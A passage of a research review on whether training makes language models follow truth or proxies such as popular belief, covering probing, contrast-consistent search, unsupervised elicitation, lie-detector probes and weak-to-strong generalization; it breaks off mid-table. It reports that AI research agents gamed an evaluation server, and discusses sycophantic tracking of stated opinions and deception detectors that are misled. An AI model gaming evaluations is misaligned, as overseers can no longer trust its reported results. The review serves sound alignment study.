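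In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained 25 retrievers, models that match search queries to documents. A person's gender was much easier to extract from the representations than the person's occupation. By Lovering and colleagues' reasoning, this put the retrievers at risk of using gender as a shortcut. The retrievers did perform differently on queries about men and about women, but the gap stayed the same when Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues removed almost all the gender information. They suspect that the gap came from the queries or the documents.

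Removing the gender feature lowered performance by about 5 points on queries that specified a gender and left other queries unaffected. The retrievers were therefore using the feature for questions that called for it. Because the feature was easy to extract, it was reasonable to suspect that it caused the bias, but that suspicion was wrong.

A broader measure, based on how well a model compresses its training data, can fail more completely. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) describes an experiment with two artificial pretraining sets. The first had many repetitive background patterns and few clues to the later task, while the second had less background structure and many clues. The compression score ranked the first set higher in all three runs. But on new data with altered backgrounds, classifiers trained on representations from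 the model pretrained on the second set were more accurate by 25 and 47 percentage points in two runs, and the third run was nearly a tie.

Li's score measures how much a model has learned overall, not how well it has learned any particular feature, so this result is only indirect evidence about the ratio. It is a good reason to measure the target and the proxy themselves rather than rely on a general measure of model quality.

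### Evidence from larger and newer models

Few researchers seem to have repeated the two-feature contest on large language models in 2025 or 2026. The closest test is Mehri and Schütze (2026), *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, which covers eleven models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took relations that the models already knew, such as which continent a place is in, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary word, so Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned the models on some of the places without explaining the scheme, then tested them on the rest. A model that had learned "crab" for Paris should also answer "crab" for Munich.

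Every model learned its training examples perfectly, which it could have done by memorizing them. Its accuracy on new cases, such as Munich, correlated strongly with how accurately a linear probe could read the original relation before fine-tuning. Across 70 relations, the correlation was 0.87 to 0.92 within each model, and 0.70 to 0.82 after Mehri and Schütze controlled for how well the model could recall the original facts, the number of answers and training examples, and how common the subjects were in pretraining text. The models' mistakes also tended to match answers that the probe had ranked highly.

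These correlations are strong, and the measurement behind them takes little compute and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They also partly address the worry about model size. But the alternative to the intended rule in this experiment was memorization, which gives no answer for a new city. A proxy such as popular belief gives a confident answer to every new question and may be just as easy to read as the truth. The experiment supports measuring readability, but it doesn't show that training would favor the more readable of two general rules.

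A frozen probe could also miss factors that affect how the model will learn. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) shows, for a simplified kind of linear network, that the relative size of the starting weights in different layers affects whether fine-tuning reuses existing features. Lovering and colleagues' method takes more compute but might detect this effect, because it trains the whole model.

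Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, tested both causation and the reliability of a forecast. They pretrained 278 small models, which differed only in their random seeds, on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They then taught each model a new task about angles, using groups of cities that were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere, and tested it on mixed groups. The models had almost the same pretraining loss, but their best accuracy on the mixed groups ranged from 7% to 50%.

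To test whether the representations were responsible, the researchers changed them. Supplying the cities' true coordinates inside the network raised accuracy on mixed groups from 17% to 90%, while shuffled coordinates left it at 17%. In another experiment, they trained two poor models to copy the internal representations of a good one, and accuracy rose to 28% and 27%. Training them to copy its outputs had no such effect. In Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text, copying representations also raised accuracy on a two-step reasoning test from 26% to 40%.

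This is the causal test that the grammar experiments lacked, though it again did not include two competing features. It also shows why a forecast should use the exact model that the developers plan to fine-tune, since another model trained the same way may have learned a different representation.

Yang and Park's models could also fit the new task by reshaping a poor representation during fine-tuning, and a measurement taken beforehand can't capture that change. When Yang and Park penalized such changes, models with poor representations had low accuracy on the training task itself. A developer who did the same might detect a poor representation early, from low training accuracy, when ordinary fine-tuning would have hidden it.

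A linear probe applied before fine-tuning was only moderately good at predicting which models would generalize well. Of the 278 models, 15 did, and seven of those were in the tenth that the probe ranked highest. About a quarter of that top tenth generalized well, compared with 5% of all models. A developer who selected the top tenth would have missed eight of the 15 good models and picked about 20 that failed.

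## Is truth more salient to language models than what people believe?

The probes in the last section learned from labels. Researchers can test salience with methods that use no labels and receive only a model's activations on a list of questions. Nothing favours sorting the answers by truth over sorting them by popular belief or by length, so such a method tends to find the most prominent difference. On ordinary benchmarks, these methods have found something close to truth, but when the prompt contains somebody's opinion, they have often found the opinion instead.

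### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to recover what a model represents as true without asking people for the answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two texts is true and the other false.
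2. Run the model on both texts and record its internal activations.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for "No". This removes most of the difference that comes from the last word alone.
4. Train a probe that turns each activation into a probability that the text is true, and adjust it until the following loss, averaged over the questions, is small.

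loss = [p(Yes) − (1 − p(No))]² + min{p(Yes), p(No)}²

The first term penalizes a probe whose two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second penalizes hedging, since a probe that gave every text a probability of 0.5 would otherwise get a perfect score.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average over ten data sets and five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that takes the direction along which the paired activations differ most, reached 70.1%. CCS also needed very little data, sometimes only a single pair of texts. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that truth is a salient feature.

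However, these results don't show whether the method found truth or popular belief, because most people would correctly answer the questions used, such as whether a film review was positive or what an article was about. The method also sorts texts into two groups without indicating which group is true, and the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

### Why an opinion passes the same test

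*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that for any yes-or-no property of the questions, however arbitrary, some probe that follows it has the lowest possible loss. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor probes that follow truth. The earlier bull question, with invented probabilities, shows why.

| Probe's answer to "Does the colour red enrage bulls?" | p(Yes) | p(No) | First term | Second term | Loss |
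|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is true | 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| What people believe | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| Undecided | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Yes to both texts | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 1.82 |

Someone who believes that red enrages bulls also rejects the claim that it doesn't, so a mistaken belief is as consistent as a correct one. Farquhar and colleagues expect stricter consistency checks to have the same weakness, because a feature that represents another person's beliefs would probably pass those too. But their proof, like the theorem about the weather reporter, only shows that a wrong probe can exist, so they ran experiments.

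One experiment used film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. When either "Banana" or "Shed" was added at random to the end of each prompt, PCA and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word, and their accuracy on the reviews themselves fell to 50%. With CCS, many runs sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word and others did not, even though the runs differed only in their random starting point.

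In a more realistic version, the prompt introduced Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and then gave her randomly chosen opinion of each review. All the methods without labels now predicted Alice's opinion well and the actual sentiment badly. This could mean that Alice's belief is more salient to the model than the truth, but Farquhar and colleagues point out another explanation. If Alice thinks a review is positive and the proposed answer is also "positive", the same word occurs twice. The probe might be detecting this repetition rather than any representation of what Alice believes.

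Another of their experiments avoids the repetition. In a few worked examples, Alice sorts texts by topic, but she dislikes capitalism and answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company. The probes then classified new texts on which she had not given an opinion. When these texts were about companies, almost half of the CCS probes predicted the wrong answer Alice would have given, while PCA and clustering mostly predicted the right one. An opinion the model has to infer therefore seems less salient than one stated in the prompt.

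Farquhar and colleagues also tested TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, where truth and popular belief differ. With a plain prompt, the methods had poor accuracy on Chinchilla. Accuracy improved when the prompt included an instruction to take the questions literally and avoid common myths. The effect was less systematic in two other models. A forecaster's measurement of salience could therefore depend on the prompt, so the forecaster would do best to use the prompts that will appear in training.

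### The 2026 stress tests

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of methods on data in which another feature competed with truth. They used Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that had only been pretrained.

Their arithmetic test used GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Each prompt contained one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge whether the first was more correct. The researchers added one of three cues to a randomly chosen solution. In the sycophancy version, the prompt included the line "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is", followed by the answer from that solution. In the other two versions, they added extra punctuation to the solution or rewrote it in the past or future tense.

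Two further tests used text that already contained competing features. One used statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact, which had uncorrelated labels for accuracy and political leaning. The other used comments from a news site, which had labels for traits such as toxicity and sexual explicitness. In both tests, the prompt named the trait that the method should find.

| Material | What the prompt asked for | Competing feature | Result |
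|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | The correct solution | A professor's opinion | Most methods lost over 10 points of accuracy |
| Arithmetic | The correct solution | Punctuation | Most stayed within 5 points |
| Arithmetic | The correct solution | Tense | Most stayed within 2 points |
| Political statements | Factual accuracy | Political leaning | All methods followed leaning more closely, except ensembles of PCA probes |
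| Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All methods followed toxicity about as closely or more, except bootstrapped prompting |

When the prompt specified political leaning instead, every method tracked leaning, as it should. The prompt seemed to work only when it specified the feature the methods would have found anyway.

There were two kinds of methods. Prompting methods asked the model for an answer, sometimes after showing it examples. In bootstrapped prompting, the model labeled some examples and the researchers put those labels into the next round of prompts, repeating this for several rounds. Probing methods included CCS, PCA and a probe trained to compare the sizes of numbers, an easy task with known answers. Both kinds mostly failed in the same way, which makes it less likely that the problem is specific to CCS.

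Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more harm than the punctuation because it is more salient to the model. They have no separate measure of salience, so this explanation is partly a matter of definition. In the arithmetic test, it may have been reasonable for the model to give the professor's answer some weight. A professor's answer is normally good evidence about a sum, the model had no way to detect that this professor was right only half the time, and it had to answer without writing out any working. If it was reasonable, the professor's opinion shifted the model's estimate of the truth, and the methods may have read that estimate correctly. The same goes for Alice, whom the prompt describes as an expert.

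The political statements have a different weakness as evidence, because low accuracy could reflect missing information as well as low salience. A small model can often identify a claim as left-wing from its wording, but it may lack the information to judge whether a politician's figures are right. However, an ensemble of PCA probes did favour accuracy, which suggests that the model had at least some of the relevant information.

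### Attempts to get past the most salient feature

An ensemble combines many probes in the hope that even if the most prominent concept is the wrong one, truth will be among the next few. Canavan and colleagues combined 128 or 256 probes, either random directions or the leading PCA directions. They weighted each probe by whether it agreed with the majority or by how well it did on the easy number comparisons. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), their summary of the work, reports that the PCA ensemble avoided political leaning in the PolitiFact statements but did not help with the comments.

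They also trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labelled examples together. This sometimes improved on other methods, but not reliably. One reason may be that the easy labels fit "what people believe" exactly as well as "what is true", because nearly everyone can tell which of two numbers is larger, as with the questions about Paris and spiders.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that CCS removes the most salient difference between the paired texts, the final word, but that the next most salient difference might not be knowledge. It proposes grouping similar pairs and normalizing each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried this on the arithmetic problems with the professor's opinion and found no appreciable improvement for either CCS or PCA.

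The label-free methods had trouble even without a rival cue. CCS and PCA did significantly worse when all the arithmetic solutions in the training set were correct than when the set was balanced, presumably because truth no longer varied much between examples. Oddly, training on only incorrect solutions did not have this effect. The salience of truth evidently depends on the examples as well as the model.

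A last test, on the larger Llama 3.1 70B, mixed arithmetic with political value judgements that have no correct answer. All the methods were roughly as confident about politics as about arithmetic, whereas a good method would have given the political claims middling scores. Bootstrapped prompting ended up marking every liberal answer as correct, which a method tracking established fact should not have done. It seems to have been tracking a point of view instead.

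### Letting the model label its own data

The most encouraging results for truth come from internal coherence maximization (ICM), which Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It searches for a complete set of labels that the pretrained model finds coherent, then uses them to fine-tune that model. The score of a set of labels is

U = α × Σ log P(label | question, all the other labelled questions) − (number of contradictions),

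where α sets the balance between the two parts. The sum is high when the model can confidently guess each label from the rest, which suggests that the labels all express one concept. The contradictions come from simple rules, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. ICM starts with about eight random labels. It then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label that the model thinks likeliest and repairs any contradictions. It keeps a change that raises the score, and occasionally one that lowers it, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

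Popular belief could also score higher than truth. In the earlier example, labelling all nine questions by truth would produce no contradictions, and neither would labelling them all by popular belief. If the model could guess each label with 90% confidence under truth and 70% under belief, the scores would be 9 × ln 0.9 = −0.9 and 9 × ln 0.7 = −3.2, so truth would score higher. With the percentages swapped, belief would score higher by the same margin. The gap between the two scores might measure relative salience, though Wen and colleagues did not use it this way.

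On TruthfulQA, Llama 3 70B did about as well after ICM as it did with correct labels. The 8-billion-parameter version fell moderately short. This is probably the best evidence that a large model can settle on truth over common misconceptions without being told which to follow. But TruthfulQA had been public since 2021, so a model may have been trained on text about the questions, or may recognize their style and treat them as a test of debunking myths. It might then do worse on a misconception that isn't in a well-known test.

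Another task tests more directly whether the model simulates human judges. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the man's. People were right 60% of the time, while ICM reached 80%, the same as training on the correct labels. If the model had learned to predict people's guesses, its accuracy should have been closer to theirs. However, this is one task with five human annotators, and it tests a pattern in writing style rather than a widely held false belief.

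Wen and colleagues also designed a task to make their method, ICM, fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as better. The prompt asked only which poem was better. With Llama 70B, ICM did no better than guessing. They had expected this because a preference for the sun has nothing to do with the usual idea of a good poem.

The poem task shows that a feature can be easy to read without being salient. The word "sun" is in the text and would presumably have a very short code length, yet the model didn't arrive at it. An equally trivial word outweighed everything else in the banana experiment, but that experiment used PCA and clustering, which look for the largest difference among activations regardless of the question. The poem task used ICM, which works through the model's own answers to the question in the prompt. A salience test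 for feedback training would therefore probably have to resemble the kind of learning that the developers plan to use.

Simpler techniques may account for much of ICM's success. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapped prompting in place of ICM because it takes less compute and *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* had found its labels about as accurate. The earlier paper also warns that such methods may fail where people hold salient and consistent beliefs that are wrong, which is the case that matters for truthfulness training.

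### Are truth and belief separate inside a model?

A model can prefer truth to what people believe only if it represents the two differently. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looked for such a difference in Llama 3.3 70B. For Charles Darwin and 14 other historical personas, it compared statements that are false today but that people of the time accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", with statements on similar topics that are also false today but that people of the time would have rejected.

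Every statement was false, so a probe couldn't use truth to separate those an era believed from those it rejected. A probe trained to separate them was still right 95.2% of the time, so something in the model's activations distinguishes the two groups. This probe's direction was almost perpendicular to that of a separate truth probe. The cosine between them was −0.003, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones, and the cosine of two random directions would typically be about 0.023 from 0. The truth probe didn't score false statements higher when the era had believed them, giving those an average of −1.10, compared with −0.97 for the rejected ones and +0.41 for true statements.

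This is good evidence that the model distinguishes truth from what Victorians believed, but weaker evidence that it distinguishes truth from what people believe now. Modern text that mentions the aether usually treats it as a mistake, so a probe that detected what present-day writers accept would also give it a low score. But many present-day writers still repeat the myth about bulls. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that truth probes may respond to coherence or how likely a statement is. A version of their test with current misconceptions would be more useful to a forecaster.

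Their role-playing experiments also show that a separate representation of truth does little to constrain what a model learns to say. After fine-tuning on 300 answers in a character's voice, the model adopted that character's identity in 98.4% of tests, but its representation of truth barely changed. On a scale where 0 is a typical false statement and 1 a typical true one, the truth scores of mistaken beliefs from the character's era rose by only 0.05. When challenged, the model defended such beliefs only 14.2% of the time. A more intensive form of character training raised the scores by 0.12 and the defence rate to 62%.

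### What lie detectors learn when truth has a companion

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) examined eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception. They asked three models to play 15 characters who deny established facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected 8,916 answers. Most of the probes seemed to work at first. But every false answer came with a character's prompt and every true one with a normal assistant's, so a probe could succeed by recognizing the prompt.

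The researchers removed this clue by placing the true and false answers under the same character's prompt. They also built tests in which truth conflicts with one other property at a time. In one, the prompt mentions that Nora privately believes 7 × 6 = 13. In another, the model has to write its answer in square brackets, but only the wrong answer is in brackets.

The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is an AUROC, here the chance that a probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance level, and a score near 0 means the probe gets the order backwards.

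| What the probe learned from | Same character's prompt | Truth against likelihood | Truth against a character's belief | Truth against following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts stated in a chat | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
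| Facts stated under honest and dishonest instructions | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Facts, plus questions with instructions to answer falsely | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probe in the last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own. In a third of its training examples, the prompt tells the model to give the wrong answer, so the true answer disobeys the prompt. These examples are counterexamples in Lovering and colleagues' sense, and they had a large effect. The probe in the first row, which was trained on similar facts without such counterexamples, nearly always ranked a false answer that obeyed the prompt above a true answer that disobeyed it.

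A probe's training data can be ambiguous, just as human feedback can. In normal use, true answers are also the ones that comply with what a model has been trained or told to do. The earlier probes were trained on data in which truth and compliance mostly coincided, and they relied heavily on compliance, although the last row shows that the same activations also contained a direction for truth. This result is more relevant to forecasting than the cosine is, because it shows what the probes learned from ambiguous data. Fine-tuning a whole model might give a different result.

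Even the improved probe may respond to other properties that correlate with truth and that nobody has tested. On a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly in all the tests that set truth against one other property, but it scored only 0.171 when both answers came under the same character's prompt, so something else must have been misleading it.

### Why separate directions don't settle the choice

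Training might still pick the proxy when truth and belief lie in perpendicular directions, if the model's activations vary more along the belief direction. Suppose they vary by 1 unit along the truth direction and by 3 units along the belief direction. If truth and belief always agree in the training data, every good answer sits at (1, 3) and every bad one at (−1, −3). A linear classifier that starts from zero and learns by gradient descent can only move its weights along the line through these points, so its weights end up proportional to (1, 3), with three times as much weight on belief as on truth.

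A true answer that most people disbelieve sits at (1, −3). Its score is 1 × 1 + 3 × (−3) = −8, so the classifier rejects it. If truth had the scale of 3 and belief the scale of 1, the same kind of answer would sit at (3, −1) and score 3 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 8, so the classifier would accept it. The directions are perpendicular in both cases, with a cosine of 0. The outcome changes because of how strongly each concept varies across the training examples, much as in Hermann and colleagues' experiments with amplified shortcuts.

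Separate directions for truth and belief let developers respond to a bad forecast by adding counterexamples to the training data. For example, adding the answer at (1, −3), labelled as good, would force the classifier to give truth more than three times the weight of belief. If the two shared a single direction, a linear learner could not tell them apart however many counterexamples were added.

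## What did training strong models on weak models' labels show about salience?

Unlike the methods in the last section, training on real feedback uses labels, some of them wrong. A model may copy the mistakes or learn the concept the labels were meant to capture. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI studied which of these happens in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. The strong models usually did better than the weak models' labels they were trained on, and the researchers suggested salience as one reason.

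### A small model in place of the rater

Burns and colleagues wanted to know whether people could supervise models that know more than they do. They couldn't test this directly in 2023, so they let a weak model stand in for the people and a strong one for the future system:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels, and used it to label new examples.
2. They fine-tuned a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
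3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

They speak of weak-to-strong generalization when the student outperforms its supervisor, and measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A student that does no better than its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that does as well as it would have with correct labels has a PGR of 1. In an image experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 classifier with an accuracy of 56.6%. The student reached 64.2% and would have reached 74.9% with correct labels, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. A less capable student reached only 60.7%, but its PGR was higher, at 0.58, because it would have reached only 63.7% with correct labels. A higher PGR therefore doesn't always mean a more accurate model, since PGR compares each student with how well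 that same student would do with correct labels.

In the six-question example, truth and the proxy fitted the labels equally well, but here the proxy fits better. "Predict what the supervisor would say" fits every label, while "say what is true" fits only the labels that the supervisor got right. A positive PGR means that the student generalised partly towards truth, even though truth fitted the labels worse. BERT failed in the opposite direction, by relying on a proxy that some of its labels contradicted.

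### The results of 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, whose pretraining compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. The table shows the PGR, as a percentage, on their three kinds of task.

| Task | PGR after ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers, even against the labels: from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap in size |
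| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and over 40% for some pairs close in size | Training a chain of models, each one labelling data for the next larger one |
| Predicting preferences between ChatGPT answers | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | Extra training on the text of the answers |

The last row is the most relevant to alignment training because it covers the kind of data that reward models learn from, but it also has the weakest results.

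These figures are now out of date. In 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* described work on a much smaller pair of open models from the Qwen family. Two Anthropic researchers spent seven days on the most promising earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23 on a chat data set. Agents running Anthropic's model Claude then reached 0.97 after 800 cumulative hours of research, costing about $18,000. However, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results did not carry over to production.

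The agents could submit their attempts to an evaluation server, and Anthropic also reports that they gamed the evaluation in ways it had not anticipated. This kind of search needs a way to grade each attempt. The result shows that a very high PGR is possible for one pair of models, but it doesn't much help someone predict a single training run on questions that nobody can grade.

### How much did the students imitate?

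With unlimited data, a student that only fits its labels should imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of 0. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this. On the reward-modelling task, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping training when true accuracy peaked would have raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on this task and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that peak requires correct labels.

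Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, found a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small image networks. With plentiful data, the student corrected the supervisor's labels early in training, but more training could then make it worse. A forecast therefore has to specify how long training will last, because the same student might mostly follow the truth at one point and copy its supervisor's mistakes later.

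The student's consistently high rate of agreement with its supervisor is another sign of imitation. The rate was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which is only possible if the student repeats some of the supervisor's mistakes. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of the test questions and the student agrees with it on 80%, the correct answers can account for at most 70 points of agreement. At least 10 points must come from the 30% that the supervisor got wrong, so the student repeats at least a third of the mistakes.

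Larger students repeated fewer of the weak models' mistakes than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. This is encouraging if it happened because truth is more salient in larger models, but it may be that a small model's particular mistakes are harder for a larger model to reproduce. The difference matters to a forecaster because human raters' mistakes might not be as hard to reproduce.

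### Same accuracy, different mistakes

An appendix to the paper tests the second explanation. Burns and colleagues took a mid-sized model's activations on a set of science questions and trained linear classifiers on them to serve as the student and supervisors. The supervisors could use only some of the features available to the student, which guaranteed that the student could reproduce their labels exactly. The researchers then compared these labels with others that were equally accurate but had different mistakes.

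| Source of the mistakes | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| The supervisor lacked some of the student's features | Little improvement on the supervisor |
| Random flips of correct labels | Much more accurate than its labels |
| A supervisor that lacked features, plus random flips | About as accurate as that supervisor was before the flips |

The student removed the random noise and kept the predictable mistakes. Tests with whole language models had similar results. When the researchers put all the mistakes on the longest prompts, which is an easy pattern to learn, the students learned them much faster than they learned a weak model's mistakes. With random mistakes, the students often kept improving throughout training.

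The most extreme test added text to every prompt that revealed the supervisor's label, such as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The student could then imitate the supervisor just by reading the prompt. Average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with around 0.2 on the original tasks. Rewarding confident answers raised it only to 0.046, whereas the same method reached around 0.8 on the original tasks.

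This may be the paper's most useful result for forecasting, although it gets little attention there. The questions, labels and student stayed the same. The main change was how easily the student could read the proxy, and this was enough to remove almost all the generalization. Lovering and colleagues had found only a correlation between extractability and what a model learns, in much smaller models, whereas here the researchers changed the proxy's extractability themselves.

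The test also resembles a realistic case, in which a user puts the proxy in the prompt by stating an opinion and then rates the answer. But the sentence added in the test matched every label, whereas users sometimes prefer an answer that corrects them, and those preferences would be counterexamples to the proxy.

### Three signs of salience

Burns and colleagues suggested that weak labels work well when the task is already salient to the student, because the supervisor then only needs to indicate which task it is, not teach it. They gave three kinds of evidence.

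The first came from comparing fine-tuning with few-shot prompting on seven language tasks. In few-shot prompting, the model sees five solved examples in its prompt and its weights stay the same. With correct labels, prompting worked poorly for most model sizes but nearly matched fine-tuning for the largest. Five examples can't teach a model much, so the largest models presumably knew these tasks already. But the models may also have seen similar tasks during pretraining, and the researchers suspected that this helped prompting more than fine-tuning.

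They also tried to raise salience directly on the reward-modelling task. Before training the student on the weak labels, they trained it to predict the text of the conversations and all the candidate answers, good and bad, without telling it which ones people had preferred. This step, generative fine-tuning, raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They gave the ceiling model the same extra training, so the comparison was fair in that respect. However, people or stronger models had written some of the answers, so the student may have learned what good answers look like from them.

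This experiment tests salience better than the prompting comparison does, because the researchers changed something about the student and observed the effect. It still doesn't show that the change was in salience. The extra training may have improved the student's grasp of conversations in general, and the researchers didn't separately measure how salient "the answer people prefer" was before and after.

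The remaining evidence came from linear probes on the student's final activations, averaged over several language tasks:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Probe on the pretrained model, with correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on weak labels, then a probe with correct labels | 78% |
| Fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Fine-tuning on weak labels made the correct answers easier for a probe to read from the student's activations, closing (78 − 72)/(82 − 72), or 60%, of the gap. The probe was also noticeably more accurate than the fine-tuned student's own answers. So the student's activations were organised around something close to the truth, while its answers still repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes. Mendelson and Belinkov's debiased models had shown a similar difference between the information a probe can read and the information a model uses.

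### Why these are not forecasts

A forecaster could have obtained only the 72% figure before training on the weak labels, because the 78% was measured on the trained model. The 72% is an average, so it doesn't show whether the tasks with the most accurate probes later had the highest PGR. The researchers tried generative fine-tuning after they knew that reward modelling had produced poor results.

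Without an independent measure, salience can explain almost any result. We could infer that language tasks were salient from the students' success on them, and that reward modelling was less salient from their poor results there. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this problem, and their questions for future research include how to define salience well, why language tasks and reward modelling gave such different results, and whether anyone can reliably estimate a student's errors without labels. A forecaster in 2023 would have needed the answers to all of these questions to predict the reward-modelling result.

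They also questioned their own analogy. Their students had learned from human text and had no particular practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say. The human simulator might then be much easier to learn than imitation was in these experiments. The results with the label in the prompt suggest how bad the outcome could be.

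A second worry was that pretraining data contain people's discussions of many of these tasks, whereas future models may have knowledge that no person ever wrote down. The image experiment partly answers this, because the students there had learned from pictures without any labels and still recovered around half of the gap. The worry about imitation has no comparable answer. For truthfulness, imitation is the more serious worry, because popular misconceptions are common in the text that models learn from.

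### A replication and a Bayesian reading

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with open models, using the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to supervise the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. PGR was positive on all 21 data sets where the models' scores left room for a difference, so the basic effect doesn't depend on OpenAI's models.

EleutherAI describes salience as something like a Bayesian prior. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the truth, but the student starts out strongly favouring the truth. A rough calculation shows that this can't be the full explanation. Suppose each rule gives 90% probability to the label it predicts and 10% to the other. Every mistaken label then multiplies the odds in favour of the supervisor's rule by nine, so ten multiply them by about 3.5 billion. A training set with thousands of labels may contain hundreds of mistakes,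 so an ideal Bayesian would soon abandon almost any prior.

The students were not ideal Bayesians. Before a network can follow the supervisor's rule, it has to learn what the supervisor's mistakes have in common, which may take more than a short training run. This would explain why students imitated the supervisor more as training went on, and almost at once when the label was in the prompt. How easily a student can learn the proxy seems to matter at least as much as how salient the truth is.

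EleutherAI also tried to make the student rely more on what was already salient. It used the weak labels to fit simple probes to the pretrained Llama model's activations, with a stronger penalty on complicated solutions to favour salient features. It then used the probes' predictions directly, trained the student on them, or removed the examples on which a probe disagreed most with the supervisor. All three methods did poorly compared with ordinary fine-tuning, though the probes occasionally beat the student on individual data sets.

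The probes should have done better if what stands out in the frozen activations determined what fine-tuning learns. But Burns and colleagues found that probes showed the same general trends as fine-tuning in their models, so the evidence is mixed. Results also varied a lot between data sets. EleutherAI concluded that developers would still need a more reliable set of labels to check whether a model had generalized as they wanted.

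### Concepts as starting weights

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) define the idea of a prior more precisely in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*. In their theory, a pretrained model is a mixture of concepts, such as the personas it could adopt, and each concept k has a starting weight α_k. The weak supervisor follows the intended concept, k*, but carries it out badly.

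They prove that a student fine-tuned on a biased supervisor's labels inherits part of the bias. Their alternative is to put some of the weak examples in the strong model's prompt, let the model work out the concept, and have it write new labels for the remaining questions. They then fine-tune on the new labels. The error that a rival concept k contributes is at most proportional to

(α_k / α_k*) × e^(−nρ),

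where n is the number of examples in the prompt and ρ measures how informative each one is. If a rival starts with 100 times the weight of the intended concept and ρ is 0.1, this term falls to 1 after 46 examples and to 0.01 after 92.

The ratio of starting weights is close to a formal definition of salience, and under the formula, fairly few examples are needed to overcome a low starting weight. However, the theory assumes that the weak labels don't support any rival concept. If a rival fitted the labels as well as the intended concept did, ρ would in effect be zero, more examples would change nothing, and the outcome would depend on the starting weights. This is the case for the six questions, and the theory gives no way to measure the weights.

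In one experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini learned to talk like a pirate from examples written by small models. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, the small model Falcon 7B answered in pirate style but wrongly named John Wayne. After seeing several such examples, GPT-3.5 kept the style and correctly named Paul Newman. The table shows GPT-4o mini's scores on 100 questions from TruthfulQA, with Llama 2 7B as the supervisor. GPT-4o graded the answers from 1 to 10.

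| Training method | Content | Pirate style |
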